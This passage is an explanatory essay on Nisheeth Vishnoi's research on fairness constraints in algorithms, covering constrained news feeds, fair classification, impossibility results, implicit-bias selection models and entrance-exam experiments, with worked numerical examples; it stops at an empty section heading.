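# Nisheeth Vishnoi's case for building fairness constraints into algorithms

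## What Vishnoi argues, and the ideas it rests on

Nisheeth Vishnoi is a theoretical computer scientist at Yale University who works on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. These decisions include which applicants a company interviews, which news items a reader sees and which defendants a court considers likely to reoffend. Vishnoi proposes stating a fairness requirement as a mathematical condition and designing an algorithm that provably meets it while doing as well as possible at the job its owner wants done. Vishnoi has done nearly all of this work with collaborators, most often the computer scientist Elisa Celis.

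Vishnoi came to fairness from optimisation and from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists papers with Subhash Khot on the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and with Damian Straszak on a link between a standard numerical method and the growth of slime mould. His textbook *Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2021) covers the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity subject to conditions. In his fairness work, he treats fairness as one more such condition.

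Vishnoi's first fairness paper listed on dblp is *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, from October 2016, written with Celis, Amit Deshpande and Tarun Kathuria. He was then at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and by autumn 2019 he was teaching at Yale. Papers on ranking, personalised feeds and committee elections followed in 2017, and one on classification in 2018. At the start of 2026, the two newest fairness papers on the list were from October 2025: *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, with Celis, Lingxiao Huang and Milind Sohoni, and *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, with Amit Kumar.

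Vishnoi also teaches the subject. An undated chapter of Yale University's graduate catalogue, *Computer Science*, lists him as the instructor of "Algorithms and their Societal Implications". The course has a module on bias, which covers topics from definitions of fairness to interventions for ensuring it, and is meant for students with a solid background in mathematics and programming.

### The public case

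Vishnoi was already making parts of this argument by January 2017, when he led a workshop in Mysore for Indian theoretical computer scientists. *Humanising Algorithms* (Singh, 2017) reported his point that just because a pattern is common today does not mean it should have arisen. Vishnoi also observed that people can challenge a human's biased decision in court, and asked whether they could challenge an algorithm's.

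Later that year the Indian newspaper Mint interviewed Vishnoi and Celis. The article survives as a repost by gotcha!, *When artificial intelligence goes wrong*. It opens with Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest judged by a machine. The program had learned from pictures of past winners, and Vishnoi said it had picked up a correlation between skin colour and beauty. He also described a loop in personalised feeds, in which a reader's slight preference brings more articles that confirm it, and those articles shift the reader's views. Celis blamed "careless algorithm design" rather than malice. If Celis is right, better design is at least part of the remedy.

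In 2018 the two described such a design in EPFL's *When our view of the world is distorted by algorithms*. Their newsfeed algorithm guarantees each user a minimum amount of diverse content; a platform could require, for instance, that opposing views make up at least 10% of the feed. Vishnoi said the aim was to show that a fairer algorithm could be "just as effective", since platforms depend on these systems for advertising revenue. He also called the algorithms "totally unregulated", because nobody yet properly understood the effects of their bias, and thought the situation could become dangerous for democracy. His remark about regulation is now out of date. The European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms since 2023 to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, although it sets no minimum share for opposing views.

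Vishnoi's talks make the case more theoretically, and their emphasis has moved from the goals of algorithms to their assumptions about inputs. In an undated abstract from the EPFL years, posted by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Vishnoi argued that designers wanted to maximise some notion of utility and did not consider bias, so their algorithms can pass on or worsen the bias in their inputs. In *Algorithms in the Presence of Biased Inputs*, an invited talk at the Indian conference FSTTCS, Vishnoi (2023) argued that standard methods for selection, ranking and classification assume that their inputs "are what they are promised to be", when in practice the inputs may contain systematic errors that vary by race, gender or political opinion.

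According to the 2023 abstract, this can lead the algorithm to make poor choices, judged by the true values of the inputs, and people in disadvantaged groups may lose opportunities. Vishnoi proposes modelling how the bias arises and using that knowledge to design the algorithm. The abstract cites ten papers, all of them joint work, of which Anay Mehrotra co-wrote eight and Celis six. TIFR's *Algorithmic Decision-Making in the Presence of Biased Data* (2025), the announcement of a talk Vishnoi gave in Mumbai on 3 January 2025, repeats the argument almost word for word and credits joint work with Celis.

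### One feed, chosen twice

To illustrate the method, suppose a platform must choose 20 news items for a feed from a pool of 100, and has predicted how likely the reader is to click on each one. The 20 items with the highest predicted chances all agree with the reader's politics, and their chances run from 30% down to 11% in steps of one percentage point. The best items from the opposing side have predicted chances of 9%, 8%, 7% and so on.

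An algorithm's *objective* is the quantity it maximises or minimises. Here it is the expected number of clicks, which is the sum of the chosen items' chances of being clicked. With no other condition, the algorithm picks the 20 items with the highest chances, all from the reader's own side, and the expected number of clicks is 4.10.

Now the platform adds a *fairness constraint*, a numerical condition that every permitted output must meet: at least 2 of the 20 items must come from the opposing side. Write w(i) for the predicted chance of item i, and let x(i) be 1 if the item is in the feed and 0 if it is not. The problem is then:

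- maximise the sum of w(i)·x(i) over all 100 items,
- with exactly 20 of the x(i) equal to 1,
- and at least 2 of those 20 among the opposing items.

There are more than 10^20 ways to pick 20 items from 100, so trying them all is impractical. A short procedure finds the best allowed selection. It takes the two best opposing items first, then fills the other 18 places with the best of the rest. Items with click chances of 9% and 8% replace those with 12% and 11%, and expected clicks fall from 4.10 to 4.04, or about 1.5%.

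A *provable guarantee* is a theorem that bounds how far an algorithm's output can fall short, under stated assumptions. Here the shortfall is zero. Any permitted feed contains at least two opposing items, and replacing two of them with the two best opposing items cannot lower the total. Replacing the remaining 18 items with the best 18 still available cannot lower it either. The result is the feed that the procedure picks, so no permitted feed has a higher total.

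The theorem assumes that every item carries the right political label and that an item's chance of a click does not depend on what else is in the feed. Its guarantee is about predicted clicks, so if the predictions are wrong, the theorem still holds but the guarantee may not extend to actual clicks.

Relaxing the second assumption makes the problem much harder. A reader who has just seen one article on an election may care less for another, so a good feed needs variety, and the value of a set of items is no longer the sum of their individual values. In a talk at the Max Planck Institute, Vishnoi discussed a problem of this type, choosing a small set of items to represent a large collection, and referred to "complexity barriers" to controlling bias in it. When an exact answer would take too long to compute, a theorem may guarantee only a certain fraction of the best possible value, or allow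 the output to miss the constraint by a small margin, so the "provable guarantees" of two algorithms can be quite different.

Because a constraint only removes options, the best permitted feed can never score higher, on the platform's own predictions, than the best feed overall. It can tie, if the top 20 already includes two opposing items, or lose a little, as in this example. With chances of 2% and 1% for the best opposing items, the loss would have been nearly 5%. The claim that a fairer algorithm can be just as effective is therefore about how large the loss is on real data, and no theorem settles it in general.

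The case carries over from articles to people if the 20 places become 20 job interviews, the items become applicants, and the predicted clicks become a recruiter's scores. Applicants who share a socially salient attribute such as gender or race form a *protected group*. A *lower-bound constraint* requires that at least a set number of those chosen come from that group. This is the simplest of the fairness constraints in Vishnoi's papers, which also include conditions on a classifier's error rates.

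### Three places to intervene

A platform that wants a more balanced feed could act at any of three points. It could change the data (pre-processing). The reader may have clicked on few opposing articles partly because the platform showed so few, so the engineers could give those clicks more weight before they train the model that predicts clicks. The platform could instead change the algorithm, as above (in-processing). Or it could leave both alone and change the finished decisions (post-processing), for example by replacing the last two of the 20 selected items with opposing ones. An audit, by contrast, only measures a finished system's behaviour across groups.

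In the toy feed, the repair gives the same 20 items as the constrained algorithm. The results can differ in less simple problems, such as when the value of an item depends on its neighbours. Swapping out the last two items may then spoil a good combination, while an algorithm that had the constraint from the start could have built a different feed to meet it. Repair is still useful because an outsider can apply it to a system whose inner workings are closed. Correcting the data also has a practical advantage, since any number of later models can learn from them. But a model trained on data that meet a condition may not meet the same condition in its decisions.

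Vishnoi is best known for work at the second point, but the group has also worked on the first. In 2019 Celis, Vijay Keswani, Ozan Yildiz and Vishnoi released *Fair Distributions from Biased Samples*, and in 2020 Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi presented a paper on data pre-processing at the machine learning conference ICML. Both papers use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects, from all the probability distributions that satisfy stated conditions, the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. The conditions can include how groups are represented in the data, and an engineer can then draw new training records from the distribution.

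Later work by others suggests that designers need not choose only one place to intervene. *FairSelect* (Souligne and Mixton-Garcia, 2026) compared single fairness methods with combinations of them on medical prediction tasks. Some of the data were synthetic, with particular kinds of bias built in. The rest came from a replication of a model that predicts stroke within two years among patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. On the synthetic data, combinations improved fairness more on average than single methods did, with a modest loss in performance. However, the effects did not simply add up and varied with context, so two methods that each help alone are not guaranteed to help together.

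### A requirement or a correction

The rule "at least 2 in 20" can rest on two quite different justifications, and Vishnoi's public statements contain both.

On the first, society sets the constraint from outside. People may decide that nobody should get an entirely one-sided view of politics, whatever they prefer to click on. The 2018 newsfeed proposal is of this type. The platform then really does lose 0.06 clicks in exchange for something of value to others, and the algorithm is meant to keep that loss as small as possible. The right number can't be derived from the mathematics, whether it is 2, 1 or 5. A legislature, a regulator or the platform has to choose it, and people who disagree about the choice are disagreeing about values.

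On the second, the constraint corrects wrong inputs, which is the argument of the 2023 and 2025 talks. Suppose that the platform has shown this reader so few opposing articles that its predictions for them are too low by half, so that the items with predicted chances of 9% and 8% really have chances of 18% and 16%. The predictions for the reader's own side are accurate. The same constraint now gains clicks:

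| Opposing items required | Clicks the platform predicts | Clicks it would really get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 4.21 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.22 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| 6 | 3.68 | 4.07 |

The platform's predictions show a loss with every step down the table, but it actually does best with three opposing items, and with six it does worse than with no rule at all. The right number of items therefore depends on how large the prediction error is. If the predictions were accurate, the constraint only makes results worse. The main difficulty with the argument seems to be that the platform cannot tell from its own predictions whether they are biased, so somebody has to know the direction and rough size of the bias from another source. For job applicants, Vishnoi and his co-authors call the true value *latent utility* and the possibly biased estimate *observed utility*, and much of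 their later work is about when a constraint on observed utility improves latent utility.

The group presents this second use as still to be tested in practice. The A+ Alliance's directory entry *Nisheeth Vishnoi* lists work ready for pilots outside the laboratory, beginning with the statement that fairness constraints "can increase 'true' utility".

Support for the general idea has also come from criminal justice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) re-examined data from COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It found that fairness constraints did not necessarily reduce accuracy, and argued that they can correct for rearrest records that magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting actual risk. A model can match those records well and still be wrong about who reoffends, so accuracy against them is weak evidence that a correction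 has worked. The case for the correction depends on the independent evidence that the records are skewed.

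## Fairness constraints in classification and the limits set by the impossibility results

The feed in the previous section had a fixed number of places to fill. But when a bank predicts whether each applicant will repay, or a court program predicts whether each defendant will reoffend, any number of the answers can be yes. A program that gives such yes-or-no answers is called a classifier. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018), by Celis, Huang, Vijay Keswani and Vishnoi, extended the constraint method to classifiers. The paper appeared at the FAT* conference in Atlanta in January 2019.

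### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm's objective is to minimize the classifier's error, the probability that its answer is wrong. The fairness constraint applies to a rate that the user picks and the algorithm computes separately for each protected group. The paper lists eleven such rates. The two that matter most here are the *statistical rate*, which is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, and the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of a group's positive decisions that are wrong.

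The *fairness ratio* is the lowest group's value on the chosen measure divided by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means the groups are equal on that measure. The user requires a ratio of at least τ, a number between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.8 and statistical rate as the measure, a bank that lends to 50% of male applicants must lend to at least 40% of female applicants.

False discovery rate is the harder of the two measures because it is a fraction whose top and bottom both depend on the classifier. Optimisers work efficiently when the permitted options form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted options is also permitted. Suppose one classifier approves 100 people in each of two groups and is wrong about 20 in each. A second approves 100 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and is wrong about 40% of them in both. Each classifier has a fairness ratio of 1, because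 its error rate is the same for both groups. If a coin toss decides which classifier to use for each person, the first group gets 100 approvals on average, 30 of them wrong, and the second gets 200, 70 of them wrong. The rates are now 30% and 35%, so the mixture breaks the equal-rates rule that both classifiers met.

Fixed bounds avoid this problem. If both classifiers keep every group's rate between 20% and 40%, so does any mixture of them. The condition "wrong yeses divided by all yeses is at most 0.4" is the same as "wrong yeses are at most 0.4 times all yeses", which is linear in the classifier's decisions.

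Celis and colleagues therefore replace the one hard problem with about τ/ε easier ones, where ε is a small tolerance. Problem i requires every group's rate to lie between (i − 1)ε and iε/τ. With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, there are 80 problems, and the 41st allows rates from 0.40 to 0.5125. The algorithm solves them all and keeps the classifier with the lowest error.

This search always covers the best fair classifier. That classifier's lowest group rate falls at the bottom of one of the bands, and its highest is at most 1/τ times as large, so all its group rates fit inside that band. However, the search allows the ratio to fall slightly below τ, to 0.78 in the 41st band, and much further in the lowest bands, where the rates are close to zero. Imposing two constraints at once multiplies the number of problems, here to 6,400.

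Each of the easier problems has a simple solution. With no constraint, the most accurate classifier gives a yes whenever a person's chance of being a true yes exceeds 0.5. A constraint on statistical rates moves this cut-off. When the classifier can see group membership, the cut-off for a group becomes:

0.5 − λ / (the group's share of the population)

The algorithm computes a λ for each group, which is positive if the group would otherwise fall below the lower bound, negative if it would exceed the upper bound, and zero if neither bound changes the result. If the group is half the population and λ = 0.05, its cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.4, so a member for whom a yes has a 45% chance of being correct now gets a yes. At the new cut-off, a yes is wrong 60% of the time and a no 40%, so each extra yes there adds 0.2 expected errors.

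Finding the right λ is a convex problem, which standard methods solve quickly. Bounds on false discovery rates require two such numbers per group and a correction that varies from person to person, but the solution is still a shifted cut-off. To the authors' knowledge, no earlier framework could constrain false discovery rates with a provable guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

So far the algorithm has worked with true probabilities. In practice it has only a sample, from which it estimates how features, groups and outcomes occur together. The paper's main theorem bounds the damage from a poor estimate:

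- The classifier's error is at most that of a benchmark classifier plus 2d.
- The lowest group's rate is at least τ times the highest group's, minus ε and minus κ.

Here d is the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The term κ is twice the largest error in the estimate of any group's rate, over all possible classifiers. The benchmark is the most accurate classifier that meets a slightly stricter rule, with κ added to the requirement.

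If d is 0.05, the classifier may be wrong up to 10 percentage points more often than the benchmark. Calculating d or κ exactly requires knowing the true distribution, so a user can learn from the theorem what the guarantee depends on, but not how good it is in a particular case. The theorem also relies on group membership being recorded correctly, an assumption that *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) relaxes.

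### Why the measures conflict

A user can constrain this algorithm on several fairness measures at once, but some combinations have no useful solution. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who actually have the predicted outcome. The *impossibility results* are theorems showing that certain fairness measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ, except in special cases.

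They grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the second fact leads to the first kind of disparity. The proof is one identity:

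FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the group's base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the group's positive decisions that are right, or 1 minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the classifier misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who are not true cases but get a positive decision anyway.

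The identity follows from counting. Take two groups of 1,600 defendants, with PPV at 0.75 and FNR at 0.25 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 800 people reoffend and the classifier correctly flags 600 of them. Since three in four positive decisions are right, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.25. In the second group the base rate is 0.25, so 400 people reoffend and the classifier correctly flags 300 of them. It also wrongly flags 100 of the 1,200 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.083. Any classifier with these values of PPV and FNR will have the same threefold gap in false positive rates between these two groups.

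Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, among whom the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates, the identity implies that equal PPV and equal FNR would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. All three measures can be equal across the groups if base rates are equal or if the classifier produces no false positives.

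Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of the impossibility result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 are true cases. The average score of true cases must be the same in both groups. The average score of people who are not true cases must also be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

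Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If the average score is a for true cases and b for the others, then pa + (1 − p)b = p. Two groups with different values of p can share the same a and b only if a = 1 and b = 0, which means prediction is perfect.

### What a ratio below 1 buys

Celis and colleagues cite both results as reasons not to insist on exact equality. Their algorithm lets the user choose the fairness measure and set τ below 1.

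With the two groups of 1,600, suppose the user accepts a ratio of 0.8 on both false discovery rate and the share of true cases caught, and the second group's figures stay as they were. The first group can then have a false discovery rate of 0.20, against 0.25 for the second, and the classifier can catch 60% of its true cases, against 75%. The first group's false positive rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which raises the fairness ratio on that measure from 0.33 to 0.56. This is a real improvement but still well short of 0.8, and the classifier now misses 40% of the first group's true cases instead of 25%. The ratio also depends on how a measure is worded. The shares of true cases caught, 60% and 75%, give a ratio of 0.8, but the shares missed, 40% and 25%, give 0.63.

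Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar general result. Scores can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal, so relaxing the conditions slightly cannot remove a large conflict.

The 2018 paper quantifies the accuracy lost at each setting. For every person whose decision the constraint changes, the expected number of errors rises by twice the distance between that person's probability of a positive label and 0.5. A user could compare the total increase under several constraints before choosing one.

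It seems to us fair to say that this makes the conflict adjustable without settling it.

The accuracy lost by imposing a fairness constraint doesn't determine which fairness measure to choose. A court that wants a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for everyone will want equal false discovery rates, while one that wants people who would not reoffend to face the same risk of a wrong rating will want equal false positive rates. The loss is also measured against recorded outcomes, so it can mislead if those records are biased.

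### Results on income, credit and crime data

The paper's main test used the Adult data, which record the demographics of 45,222 people and whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The protected groups were men and women. The authors trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest, and averaged over five random splits:

| Constraint on | Accuracy | Statistical rate ratio | False discovery ratio |
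|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Statistical rate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| False discovery rate | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The constraint on statistical rate worked as intended but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. It also nearly halved the false discovery ratio. Fewer women than men in the data have high incomes, so a classifier that gives women more positive decisions will tend to get more of those decisions wrong. An earlier method designed for statistical rates reached a ratio of 0.83 with an accuracy of 0.79, so the new algorithm's advantage was its flexibility more than its accuracy. The constraint on false discovery rate had almost no disparity to correct.

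With both constraints, accuracy fell to 0.44. Celis and colleagues thought this was likely due to the difficulty of combining accuracy with several fairness measures, and cited impossibility theorems by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. But those theorems don't rule out having equal statistical rates and equal false discovery rates together. A classifier could classify 10 of every 100 people in each group as positive and be wrong about 2 of those 10, even if base rates differ, as long as each group has at least 8 true cases per 100. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) checked seven common measures and found that every pair can hold together over a range of base rates, but only 5 of the 35 possible triples can, and no set of four can.

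In the Adult data, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A classifier that labelled a random 1% of people as high earners would have equal statistical rates, a false discovery ratio of about 0.78 and an accuracy of about 0.75. It would be useless, yet it would beat the doubly constrained classifier on all three measures. The conflict between fairness measures therefore cannot explain the doubly constrained classifier's accuracy of 0.44.

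The crude estimate of the distribution is a more likely cause. The authors used Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent and follow bell curves within each class, and they attributed some of their other weak results to its simplicity. Accuracy under the double constraint also varied widely between the five splits, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

Results on the two other datasets were mixed. On German credit records for about 1,000 people, the algorithm reached a false discovery ratio of about 0.99, against 0.85 for the best rival. On COMPAS it reached only 0.80, while a rival that adjusts a finished classifier's cut-offs reached 0.98. The authors again pointed to the poor fit of the Gaussian model, as their theorem would predict.

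The algorithm is available in AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit. The toolkit's documentation gives a default τ of 0.8 and lists only two supported measures, false discovery rate and statistical rate. Users who want any other measure must write the optimisation code themselves, so the software is much less general than the theory.

### How newer methods compare

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) is the most direct recent comparison. Its method starts from a trained model and finds which combinations of true and false positive rates each group can reach. It then picks the most accurate combination that meets every constraint and randomly changes a few of the model's predictions to achieve it.

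On COMPAS, Jiang and Dobriban required that statistical rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value all differ by at most 0.05 between black and white defendants. Over 50 runs, accuracy was 0.68 for the unconstrained model, 0.61 for the new method and 0.50 for the 2018 algorithm. An "oracle" that tuned itself on the test data, which no real user could do, reached 0.62. So the constraints themselves account for only about 6 of the 18 points that the 2018 algorithm lost. Jiang and Dobriban note that estimating the cut-offs can be highly sensitive to noise, which fits the explanation for the Adult result. However, they ran their own implementation of the 2018 algorithm and judged it on differences between groups, although it was designed for ratios.

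Their results also show that a nearly optimal method met the four constraints partly by widening the gap between the groups on a fifth measure, the false omission rate (the share of negative decisions that are wrong). That gap grew from 0.03 to 0.15, and the oracle did no better.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied fairness constraints to already-trained models by setting group-specific cut-offs. In eight evaluations across different fields, it found that the constraints helped in some cases and did harm in others.

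The 2018 guarantee does not apply directly to neural networks. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the constraints in that setting as non-convex, non-smooth and large-scale. A rate based on yes-or-no answers stays flat as the network's weights change slightly and then jumps, which gives the usual training methods no direction in which to adjust the weights. Some newer methods let the user adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy after training, whereas the 2018 algorithm must solve its problems again for each τ. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) presents one such method, and still uses Adult and COMPAS among its four test datasets.

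### Group membership at decision time

In the worked case, a person with a 45% chance gets a yes in one group and might get a no in another. Celis and colleagues acknowledged that such a classifier can involve disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Their paper also has a version that does not use group membership when making decisions. For statistical rates, that version weights the correction by the probability that a person belongs to the group, given their other features. Two people who match on those features always get the same answer, but the features partly substitute for the group label, and training still requires everyone's group.

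In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Xiang described a conflict between technical methods and US law. Most methods for reducing bias use protected attributes or proxies for them, while anti-discrimination doctrine strongly prefers decisions that are blind to them. Xiang warned that the law might permit biased algorithms and prohibit the corrections. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes, but it dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020. According to Xiang, worries about liability were already keeping companies from using methods for reducing bias, and even from measuring it.

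As a solution, Xiang proposes a causal test in which a court would consider whether an algorithm uses group membership to cancel an effect of race in the data or to add to one. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions did not concern algorithms, but it has probably made group-specific cut-offs harder to defend. Some designers now avoid them. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps a single cut-off for everyone because of legal constraints and looks for the best balance of fairness and performance it allows.

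## Constraints as a correction for biased evaluations

The 2018 classifier treats its training records as correct, so when a fairness constraint changes an answer, the change usually looks like a loss of accuracy. Vishnoi's 2023 talk started instead from the worry that the inputs are wrong. Much of the group's work on that problem builds on a model from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018).

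### The model and the Rooney Rule

Applicants fall into two groups. For group A the selector sees each applicant's latent utility, or true value, correctly. For group B the selector sees an observed utility of

β × latent utility

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.4, a B applicant worth 9 looks like one worth 3.6. (Kleinberg and Raghavan divide by a number above 1, which comes to the same thing.) They chose a multiplier because it roughly fits data on human evaluators, including a 1997 study in which reviewers of Swedish fellowship applications marked women below men with similar output.

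They wanted to know when the Rooney Rule helps. The US National Football League adopted the rule in 2002, requiring teams looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. The league raised the number to two in 2020, according to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020), and companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft have used versions of the rule. Supporters argue that it offsets a bias that keeps good candidates off the shortlist. Critics reply that the strongest candidates may all come from the majority, in which case the rule weakens the shortlist.

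### Four places, eight applicants

Suppose the true values are 10, 8, 6 and 4 in group A and 9, 7, 5 and 3 in group B, and β is 0.4. The selector sees B's values as 3.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2. Even the weakest A applicant, at 4, looks better than the best B applicant, so all four places go to group A. A lower-bound constraint changes the result as follows:

| Places required for B | Total the selector sees | True total |
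|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 28 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 33 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 34 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 31 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 24 |

The best four applicants are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7, or 34 in total, and requiring two places for B selects those four. The selector doesn't need to know β, because multiplying every B value by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A selector who has to take two B applicants therefore takes the best two, whether β is 0.4 or 0.04. The original Rooney Rule, which requires one place, achieves most of the gain.

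Full recovery depends on the bias being the same for everyone in the group. If the evaluator marks the best B applicant down further, from 9 to 1.8, the constraint brings in the applicants worth 7 and 5 instead. The true total is then 30, which is still more than 28, but no minimum for the group can recover 34.

Reserving a place can also backfire when group B is small, even if the groups are equally good and the bias is extreme. Kleinberg and Raghavan considered a committee that picks two finalists and ranks every A applicant above every B applicant. They assumed that true values follow a power law, in which a few people account for much of the total, as with scientific citations. In one such distribution, the chance that a person's value exceeds t is 1/t². On average, the second-best A applicant is worth half as much as the best, and if group B has r times as many applicants as group A,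 its best applicant is worth √r times as much as A's best. Reserving a place for B therefore raises the expected total only if √r is more than 1/2, that is, if group B is more than a quarter the size of group A. The condition is stricter when the bias is milder.

### How many places to reserve

In the example, two was the right number because two of the best four applicants were in group B. In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020), Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi asked how a policymaker could find the right number in general. They studied rankings, in which people near the top count for more, and set a minimum number of people from each group in the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on.

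Their first theorem is that suitable minimums always recover the best ranking, however strong the bias. The true order in the example alternates A, B, A, B, so the policymaker requires at least one B applicant in the top two and two in the top four. The biased selector puts the A applicant with value 10 first, because A applicants look better, then has to put the B applicant with value 9 second to meet the minimum, and continues down the true order. But the policymaker had to know the true order to set the minimums. Celis and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, the right minimums depend on the unseen values.

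Their second theorem also assumes that the true values in both groups come from the same distribution. Group labels are then scattered at random through the true ranking, so group B's expected share of the top k equals its share of the pool. If B makes up a quarter of a large pool, the true top 100 contains 25 B applicants on average, and by the theorem the chance that it contains 10 or fewer is at most about 1%.

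A third theorem shows that proportional minimums, which a policymaker can set knowing only the group sizes, recover nearly all the lost value when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are many places. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, 500 places and β = 0.4. No B applicant appears to be worth more than 0.4, while about 600 A applicants are, so group A gets every place and the average true value of those selected is 0.75. Requiring 250 from group B selects the top quarter of each group and raises the average to 0.875.

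### The entrance-exam tests

Celis and colleagues tested the idea on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most prestigious engineering colleges. The data cover 384,977 students, about a quarter of them women. The average score was 30.8 for men and 21.2 for women, and the highest score was 424. The two distributions were similar, differing on less than 8% of their probability mass.

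In the first test, the researchers treated the scores as true values and simulated a hiring manager who multiplied women's scores by 1, 1/2 or 1/4. They drew pools of 1,000 candidates, of whom a half, a third or a quarter were women, ranked the top 100, and averaged the results over 5,000 trials. With the right minimum, the constrained ranking came close to the best possible true value, and a wide range of other minimums also did better than no minimum. When the manager was unbiased, the constraint reduced true value only slightly unless it was very strong. The method therefore tolerates some difference between the groups. The test can't show whether real managers are biased, because the researchers supplied the bias.

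The second test assumed that the exam scores themselves understate women's ability, since girls in India face more obstacles at school. The researchers adjusted women's scores upward by about 7.6%, measured from a base of −105, which made the two averages equal. They then filled 10,000 college places:

- Without a constraint, women got about 10% of the places.
- Minimums between 11% and 19.4% raised the average true value of the students admitted, and 15% was best.
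- Higher minimums did worse than no constraint.

Women were about 25% of those who took the exam, so a proportional minimum would have been too high, even under an assumption chosen to favour women. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out than men's, with a standard deviation of 39 against 52. Adjusting the scores closed the gap in averages but still left fewer women among the very highest scorers. Equal averages alone therefore don't justify a proportional minimum when a college admits only the top few per cent.

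The test also included the IITs' policy, in force since 2018, of creating extra seats for women. The policy gave a lower average than a constraint that admitted the same number of students, though it was not designed to maximise that average.

### Who can know which case holds?

Suppose instead that group B's true values are 5, 3, 2 and 1 and there is no bias. The best four applicants are then worth 10, 8, 6 and 5, for a total of 29. Requiring two from group B replaces the 6 with the 3 and lowers the total to 26, whereas the same rule raised the total by six points in the first case.

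As with the newsfeed's click predictions, the selector can't tell such cases apart using the scores alone. In *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*, Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023) make the general point that when selection is based on many evaluators' rankings, no algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of the best possible quality without assumptions about the bias and the distribution of true quality. This holds with or without constraints.

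Past decisions don't establish the size of the bias either. Kleinberg and Raghavan derived a formula that estimates it from a firm's hiring history. For two groups of equal size and the power law above, the formula gives β = 0.5 for a firm that made 20 of its 100 hires from group B. But it assumes that the groups are equally good, so it attributes the whole gap to bias.

Researchers can test for bias by asking evaluators to rate identical applications under men's and women's names. A difference in the ratings shows bias directly, but it doesn't show that the real applicants in the two groups are equally strong. That requires separate evidence, such as how people perform after they are hired. We think the case for a correction is good where both kinds of evidence exist and weak where a policymaker has only the gap in scores.

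Celis and colleagues preferred a constraint to asking evaluators to correct themselves, because anti-bias training has had limited success and nobody may know β well enough to rescale the scores. They acknowledged that a hiring manager who doesn't want to hire from a group can still interview the required number of its members and reject them all, and they wanted the constraint evaluated as one step in a longer process.

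### The wrong yardstick

In the first example, requiring two places for group B lowers the total the selector sees from 28 to 24.4, a loss of 13%, but raises the true total from 28 to 34, a gain of 21%. A company that judged the constraint by its own scores would wrongly conclude that it made the selection worse, and would drop it.

If the scores are biased, accuracy should not be judged against them, and a measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy may not be real. But the company would measure the same 13% loss if its scores were right, so the measurement alone is weak evidence either way. The impossibility results also still apply if the groups' true base rates differ.

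### When groups overlap

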